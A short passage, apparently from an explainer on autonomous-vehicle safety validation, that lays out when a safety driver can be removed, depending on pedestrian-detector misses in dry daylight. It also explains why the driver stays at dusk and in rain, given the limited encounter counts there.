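- If there are no misses in dry daylight, the claim about the detector holds for those conditions. The team can then consider removing the driver there, once it has shown what happens after a miss without one. A verified emergency brake that doesn't depend on the camera could provide part of that evidence.
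- If there is one miss, the team needs about 47,400 encounters in dry daylight, which means roughly 740 more hours of service.
- If there are more misses, the team investigates them, retrains the detector and starts a new count.

The driver stays at dusk and in the rain either way, because even a year without a miss would give the team only about 760 encounters at dusk in the rain. That is enough to support a miss rate below 0.4%, but not the target rate.
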